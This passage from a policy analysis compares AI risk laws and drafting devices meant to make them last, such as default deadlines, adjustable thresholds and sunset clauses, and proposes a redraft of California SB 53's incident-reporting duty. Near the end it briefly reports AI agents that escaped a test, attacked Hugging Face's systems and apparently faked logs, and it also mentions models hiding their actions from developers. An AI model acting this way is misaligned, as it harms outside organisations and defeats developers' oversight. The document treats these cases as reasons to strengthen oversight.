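| EU rules on the most capable models | A few | Assess and reduce systemic risks | About 14 months | Commission kept the dates | In force |
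| California SB 53 | Five, for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Three months | Governor negotiated the final text | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Perhaps a dozen | Undergo a yearly outside audit | Six months, or 18 for audits | Governor signed without conditions | Duties begin in January 2027 |

The number of companies covered distinguishes most of the weakened laws from those that held, but New York rewrote a law that covered only a few. Lead time is no better a guide, since New York and California both allowed about three months. The strength of the duties fits the cases better. Each of the three weakened laws required companies to achieve some result, such as a fair decision or a reasonably safe model, whereas California and Illinois mainly require them to keep their own promises. The exception is the EU's rules on the most capable models, which require developers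 to reduce risks and are still in force.

Public attention is the hardest of these factors to measure, and it doesn't clearly separate the laws that held from those that were weakened. Colorado rewrote its act after two years of public argument, while New York's governor negotiated in private in December. Pritzker signed SB 315 before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, so the alarm that followed can't explain why Illinois kept its audit. Attention explains the proposals to strengthen SB 53 better than it explains why the act survived its first months.

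Executive support is the only factor that separates the three weakened laws from the three that held or were strengthened. For each weakened law, the governor, or in the EU the Commission, wanted to change it. For the other three, the executive did not. This fits what happened inside each negotiation, but executive support depends partly on how strict a law is. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, a bill by the same author on the same subject that required much less of companies. Strictness does not fully explain executive support, though, because Pritzker accepted an audit requirement that California's negotiators had removed.

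Six cases can't settle which factor matters most. A feature unrelated to survival that happens to be present in three of the six has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three survivors exactly, because there are 20 ways to pick three cases out of six. This comparison tries five features, and five such features would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of producing at least one perfect match by luck. The evidence is even weaker than that because the categories leave room for judgement, New York and Illinois copied California's text, and two of the six cases are parts of one EU regulation. Illinois's audit duty also hasn't begun yet. If legislators cut it in 2027 while Pritzker still supports it, executive support will no longer distinguish the laws that held from those that were weakened.

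## How a frontier-risk law could be made to last

Executive support was the only factor that separated the laws that were weakened from those that weren't, but drafters can't choose who will be governor when a law takes effect. They can choose when duties start, who may change the definitions, who pays for the regulator and what happens if an agency does nothing. These choices can make weakening a law slower and more difficult, though they have drawbacks and a later legislature can still delete any clause.

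### How a bargain comes undone

A law records a bargain among the legislators who voted for it. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators, who have little time to watch an agency, can hold it to that bargain largely through the procedures it must follow. If an agency has to publish a draft, take comments and give evidence for its choices, the groups that backed the law hear about a change early enough to object. Legislators can also control when an agency acts, which Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) describes as a more basic tool that scholars had largely overlooked.

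Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied in 1989 that the coalition behind a law may itself break up or lose power, and that measures to keep an agency from straying can make the law more vulnerable when that happens. An agency that closely follows the current legislature's wishes will follow the next one's just as closely. An independent agency can resist later politicians, but it may also ignore the ones who created it.

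Both agencies and legislators have weakened AI laws. New York City's consumer agency narrowed the city's hiring law by rule, whereas in Colorado and the EU, legislators changed the law. The change in Colorado didn't require a new coalition, since Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both versions.

Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs pointed out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that a policy can become hard to reverse without any special voting rule. A law that creates groups with an interest in keeping it, or that is expensive to reverse, can be as secure as one with formal protection against repeal. Most of the options for making a frontier-risk law last are informal in this way.

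### Early duties and strict defaults

The simplest protection against postponement is to leave little time for it. California's SB 53 did this by starting all its main duties three months after enactment, and the EU did the same with its new bans on sexual imagery. A short lead time works for duties that need no further rules, such as publishing a safety framework, telling the truth about a model's risks or reporting incidents to an existing office, but not for audits if nobody has yet trained the auditors.

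An early start means that companies and officials begin unprepared, so the first reports will be uneven. Splitting a law into early and late duties also makes the late ones easier to repeal, because legislators can remove them without disrupting anything already in operation. Illinois's audit requirement is in that position until January 2028.

For duties that do need rules, a legislature can add a "hammer", a strict default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. Congress added several when it amended the hazardous-waste law in 1984. It had reason to distrust ordinary deadlines. The original 1976 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eighteen months to set standards for waste facilities, and the agency issued the first of them about two years late.

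The 1984 amendments, as printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, required the EPA to decide which hazardous wastes companies could still bury or store on land. It had to decide on a third of the listed wastes within 45 months, two-thirds within 55 and all of them within 66. If it missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could still put the undecided wastes in a landfill or holding pond, but only if the site met the standards for new facilities and the waste's producer certified that it had found no practical alternative. If the agency missed the last deadline, the law banned all land disposal of any waste it had not decided on.

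The EPA (1990) issued its final rule on 8 May 1990, the day of the last deadline. The rule affected 349 listed wastes and would cost companies an estimated $350 million to $440 million a year. In the same 1984 law, Congress gave the agency until March 1988 to revise its rules for ordinary landfills, but set no default if it missed that date. The agency signed those rules in September 1991, three and a half years late, after three environmental groups sued. Ordinary landfills often belong to local governments, which may have made those rules harder politically, so the lack of a default may not explain the whole delay.

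The deadlines also protected the agency from the White House. In 1986, a court ruled that the president's budget office could not delay the rules past their statutory dates by withholding approval (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) reports that agencies miss ordinary statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them, and that hammers seem to work better. But it also cites a case study which found that hammers led an agency to neglect other duties, pass decisions to junior staff and leave too little time for some scientific questions. The 1984 deadlines were already straining the EPA a year later, according to the trade journal article *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources*.

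A hammer also changes companies' incentives. Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. One set strict mortgage lending standards that would apply automatically if the new consumer finance agency wrote no rules within eighteen months. Any rules had to take effect within a year of being issued, so lenders could not lobby for endless extensions. Lenders supplied data, won some changes and did not sue. More than a decade later, their trade groups asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

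Congress told the Federal Reserve to set a "reasonable and proportional" limit on the fees that shops pay on debit-card purchases, but gave no default figure, so banks would face no limit if they got the rule struck down. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Retailers challenged the rule as too generous to banks, and a district court struck it down in 2025. That decision is on appeal. Lipton argues that a default cap of about ten cents would have given both sides a reason to accept a sensible rule. Two cases can't prove this, and mortgage lenders were in a weak position to object because they had just helped to cause a financial crisis.

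The negotiators over New York's RAISE Act could have tried to save the ban on unreasonably risky releases by requiring written approval from an outside evaluator for each new model until the state's AI office defined "unreasonable risk". Developers would then have wanted the office to write a clear definition quickly. But a late definition could have stalled releases, so the governor might well have rejected this version too.

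The EU's AI Act shows how a hammer can fail. Its high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not the technical standards were ready, which amounted to a strict default. The standards were late, and legislators removed the default six days before it would have applied. A default has to be burdensome enough that companies want the rules, but mild enough that legislators will let it take effect. The 1984 amendments did this by setting milder defaults at the earlier dates and letting the EPA grant extensions of up to two years where the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste.

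### Thresholds that an agency can change

A numerical threshold in a statute goes out of date unless someone can change it, but reopening the statute to do so exposes every other clause to amendment. Letting an agency update the threshold avoids this. The EU lets the Commission adjust its compute threshold for general-purpose models. In California, SB 1047 would have let a new state body update its definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis, and an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general.

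The final SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature but requires a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the department's report as due every year with no end date.

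The review regularly gives legislators expert reasons to repair the law, but they can ignore it. It also does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", the one that failed in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

No formula can replace this judgement, because somebody has to decide which of two aims matters more for a compute threshold, and the answer may change. The threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient if the aim were to keep covering every model as capable as the best of September 2025. It would have to rise as developers spent more if the aim were to cover only models near the frontier.

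The main risk is that the agency narrows the law, as New York City's agency did. Legislators can reduce that risk by letting the agency widen coverage through ordinary rulemaking but requiring it to publish evidence before narrowing coverage. Companies would object that this is lopsided, and their objection would be reasonable if the law's threshold began to cover harmless models.

### Regulators, auditors and insurers

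Legislators who can't win a vote to repeal a law can still cut its regulator's budget. A regulator funded by fees, like New York's new office, is less vulnerable to such cuts. Congress went further with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency behind the mortgage rules, by funding it from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Independent funding therefore protects an agency's budget unless a majority is willing to change the statute.

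Fees also give the companies that pay them some influence over the regulator. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years after the agency negotiates terms with the industry. Very few companies would pay fees to a frontier regulator. If five developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million and have a reason to want a smaller office.

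Frontier-risk laws lack defenders, and requiring audits can create some. Once auditing firms have hired staff and sold yearly audits, they lose business if the legislature drops the requirement. They also have the expertise to answer a developer's claim that audits are impossible. However, they would defend a useless audit just as firmly, and an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

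A state could require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers lose money when a company they cover causes harm, so they would charge more for weak safeguards and might support rules that reduce their losses. None of the three state frontier laws requires such insurance. The nearest precedent is nuclear power, where American operators have had to carry private insurance since 1957. Congress also capped their liability, because insurers would not cover the worst case. AI insurers would probably limit their cover in the same way, which would leave them with little financial stake in preventing the largest catastrophes.

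A law also needs a way around an official who refuses to act. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that laws relying on a cooperative executive are brittle, and gives the example of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress. Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation complains to the Labor Department but can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. A hostile department could still rule hastily against the worker, but it couldn't stall the complaint indefinitely. The essay concedes that spreading authority this way can also slow down a government trying to do something useful.

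### Orders, rules, statutes and ballot measures

The form of a law determines who can undo it and how much work that takes.

| Form | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | By signing another order |
| Federal agency rule | The agency, Congress or a court | Usually by new rulemaking, a vote or a ruling |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court | By passing another statute, or by a ruling |
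| California ballot measure | Voters, a court, or legislators within limits set by the measure | By another vote, a ruling or a permitted amendment |

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to share safety test results with the government before releasing the systems. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term (Reuters, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025).

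Some of the order's effects outlasted it. Federal agencies had already met many of its deadlines and published testing guidance, according to SC Media, so the revocation mainly stopped the continuing reports, which an order can require only while it is in force. California and New York later wrote the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into statute.

Agency rules are supposed to be sturdier because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons, but it can stop enforcing a rule before repealing it. The Commerce Department, for example, issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models, and companies had to start complying on 15 May. On 13 May the department's export-control bureau announced that it would rescind the rule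 and had told its staff not to enforce it (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

A year later, the department had still not taken the formal steps. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect and that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so relying on the press release carried some risk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), the investment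 writer Michael Gayed dates the formal repeal to about the same time. The diffusion rule therefore remained valid law for about eighteen months, though nobody enforced it.

Federal instructions on agencies' own use of AI changed in a similar way. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) compares a 2024 memorandum with its April 2025 replacement. The replacement kept the requirements for human oversight, appeals and inventories of agencies' AI systems, but dropped the duty to notify people and let them opt out. Congress had written the inventories into a statute in 2022, which helps explain why they survived, although oversight and appeals survived too. Notification may also have been dropped because officials gain little from it, whereas they can use an inventory themselves.

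A statute is harder to undo than an order or a rule, but Colorado's act shows that a determined legislature can do it in two weeks. California's constitution gives stronger protection to laws passed by voters, because legislators can't change them unless voters agree or the measure allows it. In 2018, the legislature passed a privacy act to keep a privacy campaign's initiative off the ballot. After industry groups pressed for amendments, the campaigners sought this stronger protection in 2020 with Proposition 24, which won about 56% of the vote. It lets legislators amend the law by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that further its purpose.

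This barrier constrains legislators, but it didn't constrain the agency that the measure created. The California Privacy Protection Agency was supposed to finish its rules by July 2022. Frazier notes in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that it fell behind and a court postponed enforcement. The agency didn't complete its rules on automated decisions until 2025, after narrowing them heavily. Proposition 24 had protected the law well against a later coalition but poorly against its own regulator, much as Horn and Shepsle would predict. A strict default for automated decisions would have covered the period before the agency finished its rules.

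Ballot measures also have practical limits. A California campaign needs several hundred thousand signatures and usually many millions of dollars, and frontier developers could match that spending. New York has no statewide initiative process, and Illinois allows initiatives only on a narrow part of its constitution. Legislators can't remove a mistaken duty from a measure, even when everyone agrees that it is harmful, unless a court accepts that the change furthers the measure's purpose.

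### Matching state laws and a federal floor

After California enacted SB 53 but before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in the two states could better withstand federal preemption. Similarity gives the laws little legal protection, because Congress can preempt several matching laws as easily as one. It helps politically, because matching laws weaken the complaint that rules differ between states, and a developer that wants relief has to win it in each state.

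If each of three states has a 25% chance of weakening its law in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that all three do so that year is 1.6% (0.25³). The real figure would be higher, because one state's retreat gives companies an argument to use in the next. States that copy each other's laws can also copy mistakes. New York adopted much of California's definition of an incident, so both laws may have missed the July attack.

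Floor preemption, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November, would let states go further than federal law. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, has worked this way for decades. The drawback is that companies would still face different rules in different states.

A federal floor that leaves stricter state laws alone is safer for states than one that requires them to get permission. Under the Clean Air Act, California can set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the federal government only if the EPA grants a waiver. In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions that cancelled three of California's waivers.

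Congress could also delay preemption so that each state duty ends only after its federal counterpart has been in force for, say, six months. This would remove most of the gap in the FRONTIER Act's timetable. Developers would briefly face two sets of duties, but they would have a reason to help the federal regulator get started.

### The case against durable law

The main objection to all these devices is that a durable law locks in its mistakes. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, compare passing lasting, technology-specific AI laws to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". They argue that a new statute changes business plans and creates compliance work, and that the people who do this work then defend the statute. This process, which Eric Patashnik credits with making good reforms last, protects bad laws equally well.

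A California rule on the flammability of furniture became an unofficial national standard. Manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants, whose health risks became clear only later. Compute thresholds are also expected to cover many more models than legislators intended.

One tool they recommend, if legislators insist on acting, is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to show that the law works, and some opponents may accept a law they would otherwise block because they know it will come up for review. AI changes fast enough that it is reasonable to ask whether a 2026 rule will still make sense in 2031.

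But a law with a sunset expires if nobody acts. Changing an ordinary law takes the agreement of both chambers and the governor, so any one of them can usually protect it. Renewing a law with a sunset takes the same agreement, so any one of them can end it. Suppose each has an 80% chance of supporting the law when the date arrives, independently of the others. An ordinary law then has a 99.2% chance of escaping repeal (1 − 0.2³), whereas one with a sunset has a 51.2% chance of renewal (0.8³). Politicians of the same party tend to agree, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

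Past sunsets fit this reasoning. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse in 2004. Sixteen surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent after the security agencies that used them argued for keeping them. Sunsets are most dangerous for laws without organised supporters, and frontier-risk laws have few. Frazier also acknowledges that a promised review may never properly happen, and that companies may hold back from complying with a law they expect to lapse.

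Dickinson and Frazier also propose sunrise clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until its regulator is ready. These clauses would avoid rules that nobody can enforce, but they reward anyone who can delay the regulator. EU legislators therefore had good reason to drop the link between the high-risk duties and unfinished standards.

Instead of statutes, the two writers recommend letting courts develop the law through ordinary lawsuits over negligence and defective products. Courts can adapt old principles to new facts, and cases reveal how accidents happened. But a lawsuit usually follows an injury and needs a defendant able to pay for the harm, so this approach is weakest for the largest catastrophes. Waiting also creates its own lock-in. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes an old dilemma in technology policy, that a technology's risks are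 hard to foresee until it is widespread, and by then it is hard to regulate.

A legislature can help keep a law from going out of date by fixing its goal and letting a regulator adjust the details. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to set limits on common pollutants that protect public health with a margin of safety, and later amendments required a review every five years. The agency set the limit for lead at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and cut it to 0.15 in 2008, without a new statute. It has often missed the five-year reviews, so a law of this kind also needs to set consequences for missed deadlines.

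Under broad goals, companies may not know what the law requires until an agency acts, which is the weakness New York's governor identified. Broad goals also depend on the agency's staff and its will to act. In the study by Ojanen and colleagues, a panel of European specialists agreed that whether AI law stays relevant will depend more on how authorities apply and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. Only 29 people took part, very few of them from industry. Even so, an adjustable law depends more on the people who adjust it, so it makes sense to limit how far they can reduce a duty while leaving them free to improve it.

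### Redrafting an incident-reporting duty

California's legislature could rewrite SB 53's reporting duty using three of these devices: a strict default that applies from the start, a fixed goal with an adjustable list, and a link to matching laws elsewhere. The existing text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Element | SB 53 | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tell the state promptly about critical safety incidents | Tell the state about events that reveal a higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt |
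| Events to report | Catastrophic harm; weight theft or loss of control that causes injury or death; some deception by a model | The same, plus any case where a model enters an outside system without permission or hides its actions from its developer |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Who can change the list | The legislature | The Office of Emergency Services, which must publish evidence before removing an event |
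| Other governments' rules | The office may accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard | The same, plus one report can satisfy every state with an equivalent duty; California's duty resumes if the federal one ends |

The redraft would exempt a model that hides its actions in a test designed to provoke that behaviour, as SB 53 does. But it would cover any model that escaped a test and entered another organisation's system. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within three days of discovering it. It would probably also have had to report the faked logs, because the test measured hacking skill rather than deception. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would also cover such incidents. The redraft adds protection against someone narrowing the reporting duty later.

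A governor could still refuse to sign the bill without changes. The three devices can't prevent this because they aren't law yet. The clear list of events would at least answer the complaint that the duty is too vague, so a governor who wanted to cut the duty would need another reason.

Delay would be harder to justify, because developers would not have to wait for rules and the office already has a way to receive reports. If the office never updated the list, the broad version would stay in force, so companies that wanted a narrower one would have to help write it. The legislature could still move the date, but nobody could truthfully cite a missing standard as the reason.

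After enactment, companies would probably ask the office to drop events that produced many trivial reports. Sometimes they would be right, and the office could agree if the reports showed that an event revealed nothing useful. Outsiders could check its published reasoning. Having to publish such reasoning would have made it harder for New York City's agency to narrow the city's hiring law without explanation. An office sympathetic to the companies could still write a weak justification, and few people outside the industry might read it.

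Cost would be a poor argument against the duty. If a developer filed 100 reports a year and each took ten hours, the work would cost about $101,000 to $395,000 a year at the hourly rates used earlier for frontier laws. That is at most 0.08% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. Filing one report for several states would reduce the cost further. The state might struggle more than the developers, since a small office could receive hundreds of reports and miss an important one.

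Congress could still override the duty after the redraft. If a federal law did so and later expired, California's duty would resume without a new vote, which could save a year or more. A developer might also argue in court that the duty compels speech. That claim would probably be weaker than a challenge to a required public statement, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public disclosure.

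The redraft is weakest against a refusal to enforce. The attorney general could decline to bring cases, or agree to a pause as Colorado's did, and compliance with even a well-drafted duty would then depend on developers' goodwill. A fourth device, modelled on the whistleblower bill, could help. If the state had not decided within 180 days whether a developer had broken the reporting rule, an employee or an affected company could ask a court to decide. Developers would fight this clause hardest, because a single elected official would no longer control whether the law was enforced.
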